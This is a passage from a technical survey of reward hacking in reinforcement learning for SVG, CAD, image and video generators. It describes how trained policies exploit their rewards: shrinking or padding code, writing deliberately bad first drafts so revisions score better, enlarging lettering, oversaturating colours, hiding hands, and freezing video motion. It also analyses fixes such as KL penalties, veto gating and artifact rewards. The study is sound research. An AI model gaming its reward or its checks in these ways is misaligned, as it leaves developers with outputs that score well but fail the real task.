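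Banning text in the rendered image would defeat the purpose of charts and diagrams. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026), for example, trains a policy to draw diagrams from written descriptions, and part of its reward is the share of labels that fit inside their boxes. It checks the fit in a real browser because the width of a word depends on the font.

The ban is also unnecessary when the scorer compares the output with a target picture, such as a chart, because writing the instructions across the canvas makes the match worse. The loophole exists when the scorer compares the output with the prompt.

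Some text requests need specific words, such as a poster that must say "Summer Sale". A developer could allow only those words and score the picture twice, once without text to check that the policy drew the subject, and once with text to check that the words are legible and spelled correctly. This doubles the rendering work, and detecting letters drawn as curves would still require text recognition.

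### Programs that shrink until they fail

RLRF's third exploit came from the length term. With $L$ for the length of the policy's program and $L_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for that of the reference, the term is

$$R_{\mathrm{len}} = 1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\;L-\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\mathrm{ref}})}{L_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2$$

with the result held between −1 and 1.

| Length relative to the reference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
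|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length reward | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 |

A program as long as the reference earns 0.75, and a program half as long earns 1. During training, the programs kept getting shorter until the outputs became unusable.

Rodriguez and colleagues explain that programs shorter than half the reference length still earned "increasingly higher rewards", but their formula is flat below half. It gives the policy a reason to shrink its programs to half the reference length, but no reason to shrink them further or lengthen them again. Either something else pushed the programs below half, or the researchers' code differed from the formula.

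One possible cause is the token limit. To save time, the researchers capped each batch at the length of its longest reference program plus a small margin. Programs that hit the cap are cut off and usually fail to render, which also pushes the policy toward shorter programs. The policy may also have learned to write briefly in general, without stopping at the halfway point.

Suppose the reward had only the pixel term and the length term, with equal weights. Halving a program from the reference length gains 0.25. Since the pixel term is $2\rho-1$, the total reward still rises if the correlation $\rho$ falls by less than 0.125, so the policy can drop a good deal of detail. If the length term has a weight of 0.1, $\rho$ must fall by less than 0.0125 for the total reward to rise.

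Rodriguez and colleagues first tried a fixed reward of −1 for any program shorter than half the reference. This puts the highest and lowest possible rewards next to each other, so a policy that aims for the best length gets −1 if it writes one token too few. They found training more stable when the length term started with a weight of 0.1 and increased gradually. By the time the length term matters, the policy draws well enough that cutting useful code makes its drawings less faithful.

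The schedule does not remove the formula's preference for half-length programs, and a run that learns slowly could still reach the higher weight too early. The final 7B model's programs were slightly longer than the references, so the length term probably helped mainly by stopping the loops that made the supervised model's programs so long. A term that is flat up to the reference length and falls only beyond it would discourage loops without rewarding programs for leaving out detail.

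### Too much code and too little drawing

When the reward ignores length, a policy can pad its code. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its policy stacked redundant SVG elements that didn't improve the picture, and it added a reward for efficient code. *Chart2SVG* subtracts a length penalty from its reward for valid code. The penalty doesn't depend on fidelity, so an almost empty drawing gets nearly the full code reward. *Chart2SVG* limits this exploit by giving more weight to the visual reward.

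Longer programs can also be better ones. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, code length and the number of drawing elements both grew steadily during training. At step 30, the policy built a motorcycle from four poorly placed parts. By step 900, it used eight parts in the right positions. A strict length penalty might have prevented this improvement.

*GVR-Coder* guards against the opposite failure, in which the policy avoids visual defects by drawing less. Its two rewards are

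$$R_{\mathrm{visual}}=\frac{\max(0,\,6-N)}{6},\qquad R_{\mathrm{complex}}=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{n}{0.8\,n_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of defects and $n$ is the number of drawing elements. A full drawing with three defects earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An empty one with no detected defects earns 1 + 0 = 1, so the full drawing wins. It stops winning at six defects, where both earn 1. The count also includes elements that nobody can see, such as a circle hidden behind a rectangle. Counting only visible elements would close that gap.

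A policy that writes CAD programs can also exploit its reward by drawing too little. Zhai and colleagues warn that if the reward measures only whether the program runs, the policy will fall back on trivial solids such as a cube. They report no experiment with that reward alone, but the warning is plausible because a cube program is among the least likely to fail and their check accepts any solid with a positive volume.

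They did test a reward that favours the right code without measuring the shape. A pattern matcher compares the program's text with the reference and counts matching design relations, such as symmetry. Overlap in the table is the shared volume divided by the combined volume. The last column measures relations in the finished solid and was not part of these rewards.

| Reward | Overlap | Relations satisfied |
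|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Execution and overlap | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Execution and code patterns | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| All three | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Rewarding code patterns without also rewarding overlap made the shapes worse and barely improved the relations. A pattern matcher can't detect whether a line of code affects the solid, so it may also count a command inside a comment. A developer should test for this before training. The full reward did best, but differences as small as 0.017 in overlap could be due to chance.

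### Penalties for bad revisions

Revisions give a policy more ways to gain or lose reward. As described above, Li and colleagues penalised revisions that scored below the previous version, and the policy learned to revise less. Suppose a revision is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.05. Revising doesn't change the average score, but a penalty for the drops lowers the average reward, so the policy does better by stopping after the first draft.

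The acceptance rule that replaced the penalty requires a revision to beat every earlier version, and a policy that fails ten times keeps its best page. The reward is the average score of the accepted versions, so a page that improves from 0.5 to 0.6 receives 0.55, compared with 0.5 without the revision. The policy revised more often as training progressed, settling at about two rounds.

On the main benchmark, adding the acceptance rule raised the score from 25.84 to 27.88, but the higher score includes help from the external judge at test time. Without that help, the trained model scored 25.44, so the gain may come partly from the judge rather than from a better policy.

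The rule also favours pages that the judge overrates. If the ten revisions are no better than the original and the judge's scores vary at random, the original has only a one-in-eleven chance of outscoring them all, so the rule accepts a supposedly better page 91% of the time. Li and colleagues don't require a minimum improvement or rescore accepted pages, though doing both would filter out many false improvements.

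### Separate credit for each reflection

*RA-CAD* (2026) also trains a policy to criticise and correct its CAD programs, but it rewards only the final result. It gives no separate bonus for revision, so the policy can't earn one by revising badly. The critiques receive the same reward as the final program because they are part of the same output. A useless critique therefore gets as much credit as a useful one if the program that follows happens to be good.

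Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ViCo*, measure whether each critique helped. Their policy copies charts by alternating between a written reflection on its last attempt and a new program. For each reflection $r$, they sample several programs that follow it and several that the policy writes without any reflection. The reflection's advantage is the difference between the average values:

$$A(r)=\bar Q(\text{with } r)-\bar Q(\text{without reflection})$$

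If programs written after the reflection average 0.8 and the others average 0.7, the reflection's advantage is +0.1. If the reflection misleads the policy and the average drops to 0.6, its advantage is −0.1. Each program's advantage is its value minus the average for programs written after the same reflection. A good reflection therefore isn't penalized for one badly written program, as it would be under the method that Li and colleagues tried.

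The comparison also avoids the problem in *MM-ReCoder*, where the policy wrote bad first drafts to make its revisions look better. Training there gave credit to the whole sequence, including the first draft. Duan and colleagues use the programs written without reflection only for comparison, so the policy gets no reward for writing them badly.

The experiment compared the full method with several variants, starting from a model that had already learned from successful examples of reflection and correction. The last two columns are from ChartMimic, and RealChart2Code is a harder chart benchmark.

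| Training | Ran on RealChart2Code | Ran on ChartMimic | ChartMimic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 96.5% | 94.2% | 77.1 |
| Full method | 98.8% | 99.2% | 81.5 |
| No separate credit for reflections | 49.0% | 88.9% | 77.0 |
| No comparison programs | 47.1% | 87.2% | 75.1 |
| Vision-language judge as reward | 94.1% | 95.0% | 72.3 |

Without separate credit for reflections, reinforcement learning cut the share of working programs on the harder benchmark by almost half. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the single reward at the end of a long sequence, which doesn't show which step helped. Giving reflections separate credit takes a lot of computation. They recommend eight samples for each average, which means running about 16 extra programs for every reflection.

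The last row is a clearer case of exploitation than most. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the training reward quickly rose almost to its maximum while the benchmark score stayed low. The final model scored 4.8 points below the one trained only on examples. If the benchmark score counts as the true reward, this meets even the strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. However, the judge may also have replaced the usual score when the examples were selected, so the two models may not share a starting point.

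### Repairing the part at fault

To find the fault, a developer can take an exploiting output and an honest one for the same input and work through the pipeline:

1. Render both with settings taken from the target. If the honest output now wins, the renderer was at fault, and the policy should lose control of those settings.
2. If the exploit is still ahead, compare the fidelity scores alone. If the exploit wins there too, change the scorer or what it sees.
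3. If the honest output has the better fidelity score but the lower total, an added term is at fault. Reduce its weight, gate it, change its shape or remove it.

Adding a penalty for whatever looks wrong can miss the cause, as Ran and colleagues' experiments with icons show. They trained a policy with a reward that combined CLIP, an aesthetic score and a model of human preferences. The policy covered its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, and the average program grew from about 300 to 6,300 tokens. The aesthetic score rose from 4.4 to 6.2 while the rubric score fell from 0.395 to 0.262.

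A length penalty would have shortened the programs, but the aesthetic model would still have rewarded clutter, and the policy could have learned to produce it with less code. When Ran and colleagues replaced the whole mixture with a general rubric, the programs stayed at about 300 tokens without any length term, and the rubric score rose to 0.591. Part of that rise is expected because the policy was trained on the same kind of rubric, but the program length is independent evidence that the clutter came from the aesthetic score.

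## When the output is an image: preference-model exploits and artifact rewards

Render checks don't help with direct image generation, because even a portrait of someone with three arms is a valid image file. Without a target picture for comparison, another trained model has to judge whether the image fits the prompt and whether its contents look right.

### What each kind of reward favours

The most common rewards are preference models. People look at two images made from the same prompt and pick one, and the model learns a score $r$ that predicts their choice:

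$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices. ImageReward uses BLIP, a similar image-and-text model, for the same purpose. An aesthetic score comes from a small network applied to CLIP's image features and doesn't measure whether the image fits the prompt.

Other rewards check the content. An object detector such as Grounding DINO looks for the objects named in the prompt, a text recogniser reads any lettering, and a vision-language judge answers questions about the image.

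In 2023, experiments with DDPO, one of the first methods for training image generators by reinforcement learning, showed that a model asked for a certain number of animals could get a high score from its judge by writing the number in the picture. According to Hong and colleagues, models trained with DRaFT, another method from that year, sometimes lost variety and settled into patterns specific to the reward.

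Newer generators exploit rewards in similar ways. *GDRO* (2026) shows that a policy trained with a text-recognition reward enlarged and straightened the requested words. The images scored a perfect 1.0, but the lettering dominated the scene and most of the detail was gone. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference rewards lead to the same few styles and colours, while rewards that check for objects lead to missing or simplified backgrounds, sometimes very early in training.

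### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Training on each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and closely related ones. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score, but scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt clearly fell. The plots for that run stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, the object and prompt scores rose, while HPS, the aesthetic score and the image-quality measure DeQA fell. Scores from PickScore and two broader judges did not improve steadily under any reward.

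Training with HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. The detector and ORM led to simple, less varied scenes centred on the named objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but colours stayed over-saturated because training still favoured gains in HPS.

Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. The examples include distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

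### Ranking clean and malformed images

To test whether existing rewards penalise such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a prompt, and human annotators had marked one as clean and the other as containing artifacts. A reward earned a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | What it judges | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
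|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
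| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | Artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance. MANIQA and the aesthetic score did worse than chance, so a policy trained on either might well learn to produce more artifacts. One possible reason for their low scores is that the flawed images in this set were also more colourful.

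Grounding DINO, UnifiedReward and ORM often gave both images in a pair the same score. When these ties are excluded, their accuracy rises to 78%, 78% and 74%, close to ArtifactReward's. But Grounding DINO tied on 71% of pairs, so it could seldom steer the policy away from artifacts.

Ties also explain why adding a detector to HPS does little about artifacts. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", Grounding DINO scored both the clean image and the flawed one at 0.9. HPS scored them at 0.23 and 0.29, so the flawed image had the higher total. Across all pairs, HPS scored the flawed image higher 47% of the time.

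### How ArtifactReward works

Hong and colleagues built an additional reward for this purpose, ArtifactReward, without training any weights. Instead, they searched for a better question to ask an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

1. They labelled about 200 generated images as having artifacts or not.
2. They started with a simple question: "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
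3. The model answered it for every labelled image, and the search collected the mistakes, such as a clean image for which "yes" was the likelier answer.
4. For several samples of these mistakes, the procedure generated an explanation of what had gone wrong and then rewrote the question.
5. It scored every candidate question on the labelled images, kept the best few and repeated the process.

The score for a question is the log-likelihood of the correct labels. With $y=1$ for an image with artifacts and $y=0$ for a clean one, each image contributes

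$$y\log p_{\mathrm{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\mathrm{yes}})$$

A confident wrong answer therefore receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. One of the resulting prompts tells the model to look for irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, but to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentionally surreal elements, such as a melting clock, because the user may have asked for them.

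During reinforcement learning, the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\mathrm{yes}}-\log p_{\mathrm{no}}}}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the reward is 0.33. Using probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answer makes ties rare.

The 80% on the pair test may be somewhat too high, since Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate from the images used to choose the question. A short question can't encode the answers for 200 images, but if the two sets overlapped, picking the best of many candidate questions would still inflate the result a little.

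### Results with and without it

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards, and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four rewards. They tested the models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt (weighted 0.7 in the overall score), realism (0.2) and aesthetic quality (0.1). Each cell shows the score without ArtifactReward and then with it.

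| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Janus-Pro-1B**, untrained | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.359 → 0.380 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.370 → 0.396 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.379 → 0.401 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.392 → 0.404 |
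| **Janus-Pro-7B**, untrained | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. The aesthetic score fell in seven, including every one that involved HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which is plausible. Consistency with the prompt rose in nine comparisons, though often by less than 0.02.

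The gain in realism seems specific to ArtifactReward, though any extra reward might help a little by diluting the first one. As a rough control, the table includes results for adding Grounding DINO to HPS at 1B. This raised the overall score to 0.379, almost exactly as much as adding ArtifactReward did, but it raised realism only from 0.452 to 0.481, compared with 0.576 for ArtifactReward.

On the 1B model, training with any of the rewards improved every WISE score over the untrained model, even without ArtifactReward. If GPT-4o's rating is the true reward, none of those runs counts as hacking under the strict definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. HPS training on the 7B model does count, because it lowered the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and realism by 0.07. ArtifactReward's scores did not rise meaningfully during training on the existing rewards, which is good evidence that those rewards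 fail to correct malformed objects, but weaker evidence that the policy learned to produce them.

GPT-4o was not part of the training reward, so it is a held-out judge. Results on two other benchmarks, both scored by fine-tuned models, are mostly consistent with its judgments. In their supplement, Hong and colleagues report that faithfulness on EvalAlign rose in every setting, for example from 0.757 to 0.930 for HPS on the 1B model. On LLM4LLM, perceived quality rose in nine of ten settings, usually slightly. All these evaluators are language models that take images as input, and they may miss the same flaws as Qwen. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' images.

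### Whether a policy can exploit an artifact reward

Hong and colleagues report no exploit of ArtifactReward, but several are possible. It ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and training could steer the policy toward whatever those 39 have in common. The policy could also avoid artifacts by generating an empty image, or avoid malformed fingers by putting a subject's hands in their pockets. The reward used alongside ArtifactReward has to prevent this, but it may miss hidden hands when the prompt doesn't mention them, as in "a teacher at a blackboard".

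The earlier test with a blank canvas applies here too, and a developer can add blurred and cropped images. As another precaution, the developer can label a couple of hundred images from the partly trained policy and run the prompt search again. This is practical because it needs so few labels, although Hong and colleagues don't report trying it.

*Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for models that avoid visible defects by hiding the difficult body part or object. Its 800 test prompts explicitly require that part or object to stay visible. If an image hides or omits it, the benchmark records a failure to follow the prompt and excludes the image from the structural-defect score. Both scores are needed to judge a policy, because one that hid every hand could look excellent on the defect score alone.

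The same work is the strongest evidence that artifact rewards can succeed. Its detector, ARGUS, learned from about 600,000 generated images on which annotators had drawn boxes around the defects. The researchers also had to protect ARGUS's own training from exploitation, so they gave it credit for naming a type of defect only if its boxes overlapped the annotated ones well enough. Without that condition, ARGUS learned to name likely defects without finding them. Its F1 for detecting defects dropped only from 0.83 to 0.79, but the overlap of its boxes with the real defects dropped from 0.75 to 0.43.

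The boxes allow a separate reward for each part of the image. At position $(h,w)$ of rollout $i$,

$$R_i^{(h,w)}=R_{\mathrm{base},i}-\lambda_i M_i^{(h,w)}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{base},i}$ is an ordinary quality score for the whole image, $M$ is close to 1 inside a diagnosed defect and 0 far from it, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the penalty. The penalty drops to zero when ARGUS has low confidence. GRPO then compares the rollouts position by position, which makes sense only if the hand is in the same place in each. The image model, FLUX.1-dev, turns random noise into a picture gradually, so the researchers let all rollouts share the early part of that process and diverge only near the end. Without this step, the share of defect-free images was 70.3% instead of 85.6%.

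ARGUS influenced both of those figures, since it supplied the reward. The independent checks are more convincing:

| Model | Free of anomalies, separate detector | Preferred by people | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 42.2% | 50% (baseline) | 18.42 |
| Flow-GRPO, one score per image | 44.5% | 42.1% | 24.50 |
| Diagnose-to-Generate | 74.8% | 82.5% | 18.35 |

FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. The human study used 300 pairs, each judged by three raters who didn't know which model had made which image. The ordinary Flow-GRPO run, which applies GRPO to this kind of generator, made images that people liked less than the untrained model's.

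### Combining rewards, and vetoes instead of bonuses

Large developers usually combine several rewards. Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists detectors for distortion and for AI-generated images, a preference model and a text recogniser. Most of LongCat-Image's preference training used a fixed set of images that people had rated, and its GRPO stage lasted only 300 steps, which left the model little time to learn to exploit the rewards.

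*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is about how to combine the rewards. Most of the researchers work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images without seeing which model made them. They trained a preference model on about 5 million of those votes and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model.

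Even that much human data wasn't enough on its own. With a Gemini model as judge, the policy's best checkpoint beat the starting model in only 50.7% of comparisons, and its faithfulness to the prompt kept declining during training. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the single score, because better looks can offset a missing object. Ideogram-4 was already a stronger model, and after preference training alone it won only 26.6% of comparisons with its starting point, which is reward hacking even by the strict definition.

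They next added a checklist. A language model turned each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, and the reward was the share that a vision-language judge answered with "yes". The win rate on FLUX.2-dev rose to 58.9%, but the policy began inserting extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the policy also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

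A further checklist penalised unrequested additions. When applied to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail, so Ban and colleagues used it only for prompts that leave little room for invention, such as a request for a spaceship with no background. The win rate then reached 64.2%.

A review of 205 of this model's failures found two recurring exploits: garbled lettering, and photographic realism where the prompt had asked for an illustration. A judge can spot garbled lettering in a single image. To detect the drift toward realism, the judge compared each image with one the untrained model had made from the same prompt.

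They tried two ways of using these detectors. One added a reward for passing them. The other was a veto on the preference score $z$, which they had first rescaled so that 0 is the average of the batch:

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The reward for an image with $z=1.5$ and garbled text drops to 0, while the reward for one with $z=-0.5$ stays at $-0.5$. The policy gets no reward merely for passing the detector's check.

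| Use of the detectors | Win rate, Arena reward | Win rate, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the "none" and "veto" models' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto did far better than the added reward, but no better than leaving the detectors out. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct visual test of the gating idea discussed earlier. The veto may have changed which images were good, since clean lettering decided 9% of the veto model's wins, up from 3%, but a count of garbled images before and after would have been more useful. The veto is also fairly mild, because a garbled image whose score drops to 0 still outranks a clean one with a below-average preference score.

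These results come from one training run per setting, and Ban and colleagues reported the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts they used to choose it. On 791 outside prompts, with the checkpoints already fixed, the order was the same, with 56.3% for both "none" and "veto", 46.7% for the added reward and 60.1% for the averaged weights. In live voting, the averaged model's Arena rating was 1,202, against 1,133 for the original FLUX.2-dev. The voters use the same site that supplied the reward model's training data, so the rating mostly confirms that the model pleases Arena's users.

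### Updating the reward during training

A policy can keep exploiting the gaps in a fixed reward model, so one response is to retrain the model whenever the policy seems to have found one. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, did this with PickScore while training Stable Diffusion 3. They used a newer generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference images for each prompt. If the policy's images started to outscore the references on average, they treated this as a sign of possible hacking. They then fine-tuned the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher than the policy's images, and continued training the policy.

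Training raised the policy's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO. Human evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons, so policies with nearly equal scores can produce clearly different images. But evaluators found the image quality lower than the untrained model's, so retraining reduced the damage from PickScore without removing it.

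A text recogniser can't be retrained this way, so Mao and colleagues combined that reward with CLIP similarity to a reference image. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, the same as with Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the new images' aesthetics 85.3% of the time. They also replaced PickScore with a small classifier that learned to distinguish reference images from generated ones using frozen DINO features. That version beat the untrained model on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and also improved image quality and match with the prompt.

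Part of the gain presumably comes from access to a better model's images. But evaluators also preferred the DINO version to supervised training in over 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics, so those images alone don't explain the gain.

A reward trained to separate references from generated images can learn to recognise some harmless quirk of the policy that is unrelated to quality. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for video by also training the reward to rank good real videos above bad real ones. Its reward model scores the generator's internal representation before it becomes a video, and the gradient of that score trains the generator directly.

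With a fixed reward, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps. Meanwhile a measure of how much the videos move fell from 68 to 28, and image quality fell from 68 to 64. Continual updates weren't enough to fix this:

| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Updated reward, no anchor | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
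| Updated reward, no anchor | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

CoRe's anchors keep the generator close to real videos. The generator also gets no further reward once its video scores as high as the matching real one, which removes the incentive to push the score higher. Still, CoRe's average beats the untrained model's only because of the motion measure, as the other five measures together went down slightly.

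### Video and larger judges

Loss of motion is a common exploit in video, since a still image can't flicker or deform. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), training on a video preference model cut the motion score from 54.2 to 2.8, so the videos barely moved. A stronger image preference model raised the overall benchmark score from 71.0 to 80.4 but left motion at 5.6, a failure that the overall score alone would have hidden. A reward that measures movement directly brought motion up to 75.0 and the overall score to 84.1. Because that reward and the motion score measure much the same thing, the 75.0 doesn't show that the movement looks natural. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also includes a motion reward among its six, alongside others for coherent and physically plausible movement.

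In *RewardDance* (2025), ByteDance tested larger reward models on its Seedream 3.0 image model. Human evaluators checked whether the images showed the key elements of the prompt. The score was 74.1 before reinforcement learning, 74.9 after training with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and 84.8 with a 26-billion-parameter one. *RewardDance* also argues that large reward models resist hacking, because the rewards kept varying late in training instead of settling. That evidence is indirect, since noisy scoring would produce the same pattern. The human evaluation wouldn't detect odd colours or extra fingers either, because it only checked for key elements.

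For some tasks, a program can replace the learned judge. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a model to make videos of an agent solving a maze. When a vision-language model supplied the reward, the policy learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but wrong paths. Rewards computed from the agent's path gave stable training, but they needed another term to keep the maze unchanged. Without it, a policy could score well by removing walls in later frames.

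## Limiting how far the policy can chase the reward

Most of the fixes so far change what the reward measures. A developer can also keep that the same and restrict the optimisation, by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, ending training early, or smoothing the reward so that tiny changes in a picture no longer increase it. These restrictions can limit exploits that nobody has noticed yet, but they can also hold back useful learning.

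### How a KL penalty holds back an exploit

If training maximises the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an exploit scores 0.3 more than an honest output, and the reference policy produces it once in 1,000 attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponential multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 20, so it makes up 2% of the outputs. With $\beta=0.03$ it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the exploit makes up 96%. The penalty therefore works best on exploits that the starting model rarely produces, and the result depends heavily on $\beta$. These numbers don't carry over directly to GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward in every group.

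Clipping limits only individual updates, so it can't replace a limit on how far the policy moves overall. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that when the policy being updated is always the one that sampled the images, the probability ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

For image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added fresh noise at each step, so that the next state follows a normal distribution. The divergence at that step is then

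$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the average next states under the policy and the reference model, and $s^2$ is the variance of the added noise. The cost in compute is an extra pass through the reference model at every step.

### What the penalty did for image generators

Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. The first used an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, the second used a text recogniser to check lettering, and the third was PickScore. The training rewards did not include DeQA, which measures image quality, or ImageReward, which measures human preference.

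| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The object and lettering results are clear evidence for the penalty, which barely reduced performance on the trained task and prevented most of the damage elsewhere. When PickScore was the reward, image quality held up with or without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. *Flow-GRPO* reports that even with the penalty, exploits occasionally occurred on certain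 prompts.

The penalty adds a lot of training time, which the table doesn't show. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of equal length on the same model and object task. HPSv3 is a human-preference score not used in training. Diversity measures how much images made from the same prompt differ.

| Training, 2,000 steps | Objects | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
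| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Same, with a KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$) | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At equal length, the penalty preserved quality and diversity but lowered the object task score by 13 points. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, which earlier sections described as a way to stop GRPO from magnifying noise, helped only slightly.

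A stronger penalty can block most of the learning. In a counting experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on prompts for one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, the model counted correctly 77% of the time without a penalty, 56% with $\beta=0.01$ and 41% with $\beta=0.04$. On prompts for ten objects, which it had never trained on, the figures were 28%, 27% and 9%.

Training for longer recovers some of the loss. Under DiffusionNFT, a rather different reinforcement learning algorithm, a penalised model scored 0.72 on objects after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, compared with 0.94 after 400 steps without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score stayed above the untrained model's, but its diversity fell from 21.8 to 13.7, not far above the 11.8 of the unpenalised run. The penalty therefore doesn't reliably preserve diversity.

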